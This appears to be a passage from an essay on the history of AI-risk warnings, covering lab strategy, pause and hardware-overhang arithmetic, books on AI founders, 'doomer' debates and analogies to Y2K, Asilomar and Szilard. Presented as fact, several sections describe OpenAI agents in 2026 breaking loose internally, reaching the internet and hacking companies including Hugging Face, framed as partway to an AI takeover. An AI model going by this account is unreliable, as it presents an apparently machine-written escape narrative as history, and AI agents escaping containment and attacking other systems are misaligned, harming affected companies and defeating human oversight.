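There is some evidence for this. Other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and Altman promised to match its commitment on outside evaluators. The blog post *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that if worried people stayed away from the laboratories, the laboratories would carry on with less concerned staff and hire fewer safety researchers, and those researchers would lose access to the best models. It adds that governments would take the danger less seriously, since the 2023 statement on extinction was so effective partly because people who built AI had signed it. The post claims that withdrawal would cause only a minor slowdown, but doesn't estimate how long it would last. A reader replied that experts disagree strongly about whether even very careful laboratories would be careful enough.

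The loss of speed is easier to see than the gain in safety. Anthropic was speeding up even as Amodei called on the industry to slow down. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say how much. If the whole frontier moved at the doubled rate METR found, a six-week delay would equal a little over 3 index points of progress instead of 1.7. But a laboratory that kept working at that rate would also gain about 3 points every six weeks.

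Judging whether Amodei is right requires adding up weeks and also estimating the accidents that other companies avoided by copying Anthropic, and nobody has such an estimate. Some of those companies might have adopted the same practices anyway, for commercial reasons. If so, Anthropic's speed improved safety less than he thinks. He also has a stake in the answer, because the strategy made his company one of the most valuable in the world.

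### Grace on an option that few people tried

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction had barely considered slowing AI down. They were willing to try to build a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, but thought it absurdly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. Most agreed only that they should avoid speeding AI up. MIRI, for example, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default, partly because it feared helping others build more capable AI. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes a later admission that this secrecy had gone too far.

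Grace mainly argues that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists agreed to halt some early experiments on recombinant DNA. Hardly anyone edits the genes of human embryos, even though no treaty covers every country and a country that did it might gain an advantage. Economic pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

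Grace also objected to all-or-nothing thinking, in which people dismiss a delay because it cannot last for ever, or a rule because it would miss some projects. She listed many partial measures, such as limiting the supply of chips, moving money into safer research and having laboratories publish less of what helps their rivals. She did not insist that all of these were wise, but she thought the first guess about slowing AI should be "probably", and that people should think hard before ruling it out.

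Her examples do not all carry over to AI. A strep vaccine offers no military advantage, and no company could have earned tens of billions of dollars a year from cloning people. Nuclear power is a closer match, and some countries held back from it while others built plants. But her argument does change how to read the trend data. Almost nobody tried to slow frontier AI before 2023, so its steady progress in those years is not evidence that trying would have failed. People have tried more often since then, though mostly with letters and voluntary promises. The measures most likely to work, such as enforced limits on training compute, remain untested.

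### Whether idle chips would cancel a delay

Some people reply to Grace that a pause would be pointless because of hardware overhang. They argue that chip makers would keep producing chips during the pause, so developers would end it with a stock of unused computing power and could quickly catch up to where they would have been.

Suppose training compute normally grows fivefold a year, and a worldwide pause holds it constant for two years. When the pause ends, developers are using 1/25 of the compute they would have used without it. They then use the idle chips to increase compute tenfold a year. Ten is twice five, so the gap halves every year. Closing it takes ln 25 / ln 2, or about 4.6 years.

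During those years the delay shrinks but does not disappear. A model that needs 100 times the compute in use when the pause began arrives after 4 years, about 14 months later than the 2.9 years it would have taken without the pause. At 1,000 times, the delay is eight or nine months. The overhang could therefore cancel the whole delay if dangerous AI is many years away when the pause begins, but most of the delay remains if it is close.

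Tenfold growth may also be too much to expect. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing for the same money each year, two years of hardware progress would contribute only about a twofold increase toward the 25-fold total. Budgets would have to grow nearly 13-fold to supply the rest, and investors may not provide two years' worth of increases at once. AI companies' purchases also fund much of the new chip production. A long pause would reduce those purchases and leave fewer chips available when it ended, and fewer still if it also limited chip production.

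The overhang could be worse than this if developers already had both the chips and the money when a long pause ended. They might then multiply their compute by 25 within months, and AI ability would jump sharply with little warning. That is a reason to plan how such a pause should end, for instance by limiting how fast training compute may grow afterwards.

Short delays are much easier to make up. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a six-week delay puts a laboratory behind by a factor of only 1.2. The laboratory would catch up in about 14 weeks if it then increased its compute at a rate of tenfold a year.

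## How histories, memoirs and the press record the warnings since 2000

Later historians may find little trace of a short delay, because a laboratory can recover the lost time within months. Founding dinners and boardroom quarrels are easier to find because journalists have already written about them. The best-known books are Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (both 2025), and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). All five are mainly about people who built AI. Those who warned about it usually appear because they funded a laboratory, worked in one, or fell out with the person running it.

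### Books about founders

Metz wrote that his subject in *Genius Makers* was not the technology but "the people building it", according to a review that quotes him. Kirkus Reviews describes the book as covering the lives of a dozen geniuses and a cutthroat arms race. Its heroes are Geoffrey Hinton and the other scientists who kept working on neural networks when hardly anyone believed in them. Fear of superintelligence matters in the book mostly because it brought in money, as when Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. Metz treats the belief in human-level AI as a kind of faith and covers it in a chapter called "Religion". He gives more moral weight to Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, because they criticise products that people were already using.

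*Genius Makers* came out 20 months before ChatGPT, and parts of it are dated. In its description of the book, Penguin Random House calls OpenAI a lab founded by Elon Musk. Three years later, Olson focused half of *Supremacy* on Sam Altman.

Demis Hassabis is the hero of Mallaby's book, and its moral outlook is largely his. According to a review in The Wire, Mallaby returns repeatedly to safety and records the failure of one attempt at oversight after another, from a review panel for DeepMind's health work to OpenAI's nonprofit board. Hassabis had dreamed of an international body, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to oversee the last steps to human-level AI. By the end of the book he hopes only to be in the room when decisions are made. By August 2026 Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis* listed him as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chairman of Google DeepMind,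 no longer as its chief executive.

Mallaby and Walter Isaacson give sharply different accounts of the 2015 meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX. In Isaacson's earlier biography of Musk, Musk left thinking the board was worthless. In Mallaby's account, quoted in a book review on the website LessWrong, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman came as guests, listened to DeepMind's plans, and then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis by helping to start OpenAI. Each biographer had spent many hours with his subject, and each portrays his subject as the one who was wronged.

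The two versions also blame different people for the race. Hassabis had imagined the best scientists working together in one secluded place, and Mallaby writes that for people who shared this hope, OpenAI's founding was the Fall. The LessWrong reviewer liked the book but doubted its suggestion that a race was inevitable. He pointed out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed to limit nuclear weapons.

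*The Infinity Man*, a review in the newsletter The Chip Letter, says the portrait of Hassabis seems meant to reassure readers, who would probably prefer that he reach human-level AI before Musk or Altman. It adds that this leaves open whether anyone should be building human-level AI. Reviewers disagree about how Mallaby treats Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who pushed hardest for the ethics board. The Wire's reviewer thought Mallaby had already made up his mind against Suleyman, while Datta, in *The deep mind of Demis Hassabis*, found the book sympathetic to him.

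### Books about factions

In her own summary, *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, Olson traces the AI boom to "two utopian dreamers", Altman and Hassabis. Andrew Hill of the *Financial Times*, quoted in Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson*, takes her to argue that corporate interests corralled the two men and turned their vision into a commercial product. On this reading, their fears were sincere but had little effect once Microsoft and Google were funding them.

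According to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book, Olson also describes two groups who wanted AI to be safer. She puts Altman and Dario Amodei in the "AI safety" group, which spoke vaguely about extinction and often pushed for minimal regulation, and Gebru and Mitchell in the "AI ethics" group, which had been pointing out actual harms for years. Altman is an odd fit for the first group. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but several of the safety researchers who worked for him later resigned because they did not trust him. The remark about regulation is also too simple, because Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, although his company lobbied in Europe for lighter rules.

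The reviewer for the Los Angeles Times (2024) complained instead that Olson was too impressed by AI. He compared the excitement with earlier hype about dot-com companies and cryptocurrency. These five books offer little support for his doubts, since their authors all take the technology seriously.

Hagey begins *The Optimist* at a dinner in November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Thiel warns Altman that Yudkowsky has "programmed" half the company to believe in AI doom, which portrays the safety researchers as a faction under an outsider's influence. But Hagey's account of the dismissal is mostly about directors checking what Altman had said. Helen Toner asked for the paperwork on three changes to GPT-4 that Altman said an internal safety board had approved, and found that it had approved only one. Another director learned by chance at a party that something was odd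 about OpenAI's start-up fund, which turned out to belong to Altman personally. Her account of the dismissal fits the sworn testimony at Musk's trial better than Thiel's theory does.

Hao is the harshest of the five about the safety researchers. She divides OpenAI's early staff into clans, one called Safety, and presents effective altruism as an ideal philosophy for Silicon Valley. In her view, "doomers" and the "boomers" who expect AI to bring paradise both think superhuman AI is coming and conclude that people like themselves should build it. She accepts that Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but argues that they also left because they wanted power over the technology. She compares the AI companies to colonial empires, which took what they wanted and said they were bringing civilisation. Her book gives a lot of space to people who seldom appear in the others, such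 as the Kenyan workers who read violent and abusive text for very low pay so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid it.

The founders' emails support part of Hao's explanation, because they are mostly about who would control powerful AI. Her explanation fits other people less well. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to promise never to criticise OpenAI, which is hard to explain by ambition.

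### Who talked to the authors

These books depend heavily on interviews. Metz did 400 over eight years for his newspaper and magazine work and another 100 for the book, according to Chace's *Review of Genius Makers by Cade Metz*. Olson's publisher mentions a network of high-ranking sources in a description that BookBrowse reprints. Hagey did more than 250 interviews, and Altman spent hours with her. Hao did about 300, many with current or former OpenAI employees, but the company declined to cooperate with her. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than 30 hours, and also with Hassabis's rivals and estranged co-founder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby Wins the Financial Times Business Book of the Year*.

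In May 2025 Altman wrote on X that he and OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books about them, including Hagey's. He added that some people were intent on twisting things. Hagey and Mallaby, who had the most access to their subjects, wrote the two most sympathetic books. Access may make writers kinder, or powerful people may choose writers they expect to be fair.

Relying on former employees' accounts is another problem. Olson's book appeared only four months after OpenAI dropped its secret ban on criticism by departing staff, so some of the people who knew most about the safety disputes may have been afraid to talk to her. People who leave in anger are also usually more willing to talk than contented staff who stay, which may make the disputes look bigger than they were.

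Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026) is unusual in giving the main role to people who want AI development to stop. In his announcement of the book, Lovely lists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yudkowsky, Shane Legg and Toner among the hundreds of people he talked to. He admits that he first looked for milder proposals so that important people would not think him naive. He changed his mind partly because of the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with turning President Reagan towards arms control.

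The most honored books, however, are about the people who build AI. Olson won the *Financial Times* business book award in 2024, and Mallaby in December 2026. The newspaper's editor praised Mallaby's book as an account of "one of AI's most influential pioneers".

### How Yudkowsky, Soares and Amodei remember it

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A year later, they and a colleague looked back in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). They report that the book was an instant bestseller, that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that a congressman held it up in the House in January. This is evidence that people heard them.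 When they describe what AI companies did that year, they list dangers: agents that began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July.

They give away copies of the book to celebrate "still being alive and fighting". Yudkowsky, who has never claimed to have slowed AI down, was less cheerful on 1 April 2022, when he announced, only partly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity.

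Amodei tells a happier story in his November 2026 essay. He started out as a biologist, hoping to treat diseases that had affected his family, and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up that work. He soon saw that AI would also be dangerous, and was haunted by the question of whether to work on it at all. He writes that he founded Anthropic because he believed it could make the overall risk lower than "if we didn't exist".

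Amodei's essay goes from his safety research of 2016 to the founding of Anthropic without mentioning OpenAI, where he spent four and a half years and helped build GPT-3. Critics consider that work the most damaging thing he did. The essay is not a full memoir, and he was using it to argue for a law. But whether his choice to build AI lowered the risk depends partly on how his work at OpenAI affected the pace of the field.

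He and the MIRI authors also remember Claude Mythos differently. He sees Anthropic's decision to hold the model back for months as a sacrifice for its mission. Yudkowsky and his co-authors write that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability comparable to a nation state's and was then trying to prevent a crisis.

### The history that Gebru and Bender tell

In Gebru and Emily Bender's account, AI's present harms were becoming a serious subject until fear of extinction took over. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who predict an AI catastrophe both exaggerate what the software can do. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a 2024 paper, tracing both the wish to build human-level AI and the fear of it to a group of related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism,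 the view that people should give great weight to the far future. They argued that these movements had inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. Adam Becker covers some of the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025), which Farrell (2025) reviewed for Lawfare in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, is more useful for working out how such ideas spread. It describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group whose members share moral convictions and a view of what counts as knowledge, and examines four of its activities. Web forums and career advisers recruit people and tell them which problems matter. Forecasters estimate when dangerous AI will arrive. Researchers turn the community's concerns into technical questions, and prize competitions pay people to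 work on questions that funders have chosen. People from the community then take jobs at companies, universities and government bodies, where they continue to spread its ideas.

This helps explain how a small group became so influential, but it does not show that the group is wrong about AI. Climate scientists also recruit students, make forecasts and compete for money, and an outsider still has to look at their evidence to judge their claims. The finding is more worrying where members mostly check one another's work, as they often do on the community's forums.

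The complaint that safety researchers leave other people out has some support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish how researchers define AI safety when asked from how they use the term in practice. Many would agree that it means preventing harm from AI, yet they often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to the field. Funding is a bigger grievance. A review of *Supremacy* on the blog net.wars repeats Olson's claim that ethicists get 1% or less of the funding that goes to superintelligence safety. That may be true of particular organisations but cannot be true overall, because in November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, a large sum by the standards of either field.

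It is harder to show that fear of catastrophe displaced concern about present harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not consistently make readers care less about them. The best-known case of a company silencing an ethics researcher did not depend on anyone believing in superintelligence, since Google removed Gebru after a dispute over a paper that criticised the company's technology.

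### "Doomer" before the summer of 2026

By 2025 journalists were using "doomer" for almost anyone who worried about human extinction, which made a prediction sound like a personality trait. Most of these people would rather call themselves advocates of AI safety, as Lovely notes in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of his article for *MIT Technology Review*. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 *New York Times* profile, called Yudkowsky Silicon Valley's version of a "doomsday preacher" and reported that at their first meeting he had put the chance of AI killing the journalist at 99.5%.

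Lovely found the doomers on the defensive. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 after enormous publicity, had disappointed many users, and people were talking about an AI bubble. David Sacks said the doomers had been wrong, and his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan said events had effectively disproved the idea that human-level AI was imminent. They were judging by how one product felt to use, but GPT-5 had the highest score of any model on Epoch AI's index when it came out, and the best score rose by another 12.5 points in the next ten months.

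Other critics objected to the reasoning. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) run a company that aims to automate jobs, and their critics say this work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they treat *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the nearest thing to a standard statement of the case and complain that it offers parables instead of evidence. Their more serious charge, made in the title, is that nothing today's AI does could count against the theory. They have a point about the prediction that everyone will die, which nobody can test safely. Smaller predictions, such as that capable agents will escape the tests people put them in, are easier to check.

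Shariatmadari (2025), in *The Guardian*'s *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, was fairer than most. He noted that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, and that many other predictions of catastrophe had failed. But he added that a serial doom-monger can still be right, and that people have every incentive not to believe him.

Some people thought the subject had gone out of fashion. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* opens an interview with Soares by recalling that everybody in AI once seemed to discuss extinction, but that people then began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and moved on.

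### After the break-ins

The reaction to two resignations from Anthropic shows how much the mood changed in the summer of 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, a well-known safety researcher, left the company with a warning that "the world is in peril". Gray (2026), in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, mentions him in passing, between a forecast by Hinton and an account of an internet forum for AI agents. When the far less prominent Jacob Coxon resigned in September, politicians in Washington renewed their demands for regulation. Prospect found this odd, since he was a junior researcher saying what Nick Bostrom and others had said for years. The most likely reason for the stronger reaction is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

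The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published that September, reversed the old labelling by giving the people who dismissed the danger a name that suggested they could not face facts. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, as saying that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover.

Much of The Nation's article is about fellow progressives who called the alarm marketing. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls it "doom trolling" when a company frightens people about its models to persuade investors that the models are powerful. Bender argued in 2023 that "AI doomerism is also #AIhype". When asked to debunk an account of the Hugging Face attack, Gebru answered that she had not spent decades in research to explain that the Cookie Monster is not real.

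The theory that the warnings are marketing has some logic, as The Nation admits, since executives talked about extinction for years and investors kept funding them. But an employee who resigns and calls his company reckless is unlikely to be promoting it. Outside investigators, not the companies, uncovered many of the incidents. And if the warnings were meant to make AI popular, they failed. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026.

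Prospect makes a subtler case for calling the alarm an industry story. It lists lost jobs, disinformation and attacks on the internet among the dangers of AI, but objects to who gets to define the danger. On this view, reporters assume that the people who build AI must understand it best, and so they treat an engineer's guess about extinction as expert knowledge. Bender complains in the article that critics from other fields end up in the "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, adds that rules written for a fantasy about the future would leave untouched the power companies have now. The criticism would still be fair if Coxon were right, because knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on how governments or societies behave.

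Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, was angrier. He noted that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and called the researchers overpaid young men who had been "spooked by their own card tricks". He thought the press should have been writing about corruption and the collapse of American regulators. He mainly argued that nothing suggests software is about to become conscious. Most of the people he attacked do not base their warnings on consciousness, since a machine might pursue a harmful goal very competently without being aware of anything.

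In November The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* disputed Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that it makes no difference whether a chess program really "wants" to win. It argues that the question does matter for predicting what AI will do, and that much of their argument makes sense only if machines become conscious. It calls them "enthusiasts", the word Kant used for a man who claimed to see spirits. However, people can predict at least a chess program's behaviour well without settling the question, and to some extent that of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

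The events of 2026 strongly supported one warning, that capable agents would go where their makers had not allowed them. They gave much less support to the claim that AI will kill everyone, since people stopped those agents. Some observers changed their position, though not all. Mallaby, who had written a sympathetic biography of a man who builds AI, said in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that governments should regulate it, the sooner the better.

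### What Hinton's Nobel Prize was for

In October 2024 Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries and inventions that enabled artificial neural networks to learn. Much of Hinton's share was for the Boltzmann machine, a network from the 1980s that uses ideas from statistical physics to learn the patterns in a set of examples. The citation did not mention his warnings about AI.

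No one has won a Nobel Prize for warning about AI, though Nobel committees sometimes honour warnings. Three days after the physics prize, the Peace Prize went to Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors, for its campaign against nuclear weapons.

Hinton's prize still made his warnings more effective. Lovely lists prestigious scientific awards among the reasons the doomers had gained influence, and interviewers nearly always mention Hinton's when they introduce him. In September 2026 he told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that a chance of more than 10% that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied "Wow". Bender would object that the committee had judged Hinton's work on neural networks, not his ability to predict human extinction.

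### Why a warning's reputation depends on what happens next

People usually judge a warning by whether the disaster came, which works badly when the warning led somebody to prevent it. Suppose a danger has an even chance of being real, and a real danger causes a disaster 90% of the time when people ignore it and 10% of the time when they act. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, and q the chance that a real danger causes no disaster. If no disaster happens, the chance that the danger was real is pq/(pq + 1 − p). If everybody ignored the warning, this chance falls from 50% to about 9%, so the critics have a good case. If people acted, it falls only to about 47%, so the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence of who was right.

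Reputations can also improve when the world comes to resemble the warning, as happened with Wiener and Weizenbaum. I. J. Good's reputation rests on very little text. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) reports having only ever seen people cite one paragraph of Good's paper. People who predict human extinction cannot be vindicated in this way, because nobody would be left to acknowledge that they were right. Their reputations therefore depend on smaller accidents and on how people explain the years in which nothing terrible happened.

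**The millennium bug.** Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so in 2000 a computer might read 00 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years finding and correcting such code, and some estimates put the cost at more than $300 billion. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the threat had been a hoax. Shariatmadari's list of failed predictions runs from Malthus to the millennium bug.

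The bug was real, and some computers that nobody had properly fixed failed. A hospital system in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a Down's syndrome test. The doubters' best evidence is that countries such as Italy and Russia spent far less and also had few problems. This suggests some of the money was wasted, though those countries also benefited from software that others had repaired, and some depended less on computers.

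The comparison between the Y2K bug and AI fails because programmers knew exactly what the Y2K fault was and when it would cause problems. They could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward, and nobody gained an advantage over a rival by leaving the bug in place. People don't agree on when AI might cause harm or how to prevent it, and whoever keeps developing it stands to make a great deal of money.

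In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They were afraid of creating bacteria that might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The epidemics they had feared did not occur, and regulators later relaxed many of the rules.

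People now remember Asilomar as a model of scientific restraint, and Grace used the halt as an example of researchers holding back. The Future of Life Institute held a meeting on AI at the same place in 2017 and named its list of principles after it. That memory leaves out that the scientists kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda, and that they were partly trying to avoid stricter laws. It also leaves out that the halt was short and was meant to find a safe way to continue. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the experiments there for several months because it thought the public had had too little say.

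Berg could reach most of the people who mattered because they worked at universities and depended on the same few public funders, and hardly any companies were doing the experiments. The laboratories building frontier AI belong to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, whose shareholders expect them to continue. The method of containment, which relied on weakened bacteria, doesn't carry over to AI either, because AI agents can look for a way out, and OpenAI's found one.

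The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later assigned his patent to the British navy to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered fission, he urged other physicists in early 1939 to stop publishing their measurements, so that Hitler's scientists could not use them. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, but American physicists adopted secrecy in 1940. In the summer of 1939 Szilard helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that told President Roosevelt a bomb might be possible and urged him to support the research. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing the terms of surrender and giving Japan a chance to accept them.

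He therefore appears in some histories as a founder of the nuclear age and in others as its conscience. Both descriptions are accurate. He wanted both secrecy and a bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. If Germany had, people would probably remember the letter as the act that saved the Allies. But the German project had made little progress, and the Americans dropped their atomic bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons.

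Founders of AI laboratories have reasoned in much the same way, and Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". But Altman was afraid of Google rather than a government at war, as Szilard had been. Secrecy was also more practical in 1940, when withholding a few measurements from a small group of physicists could mislead an enemy. By the time OpenAI reconsidered its openness, researchers around the world had been publishing their methods for years. Szilard also never had to ask whether the side that built the bomb first would be able to control it, because a bomb does not make its own plans.
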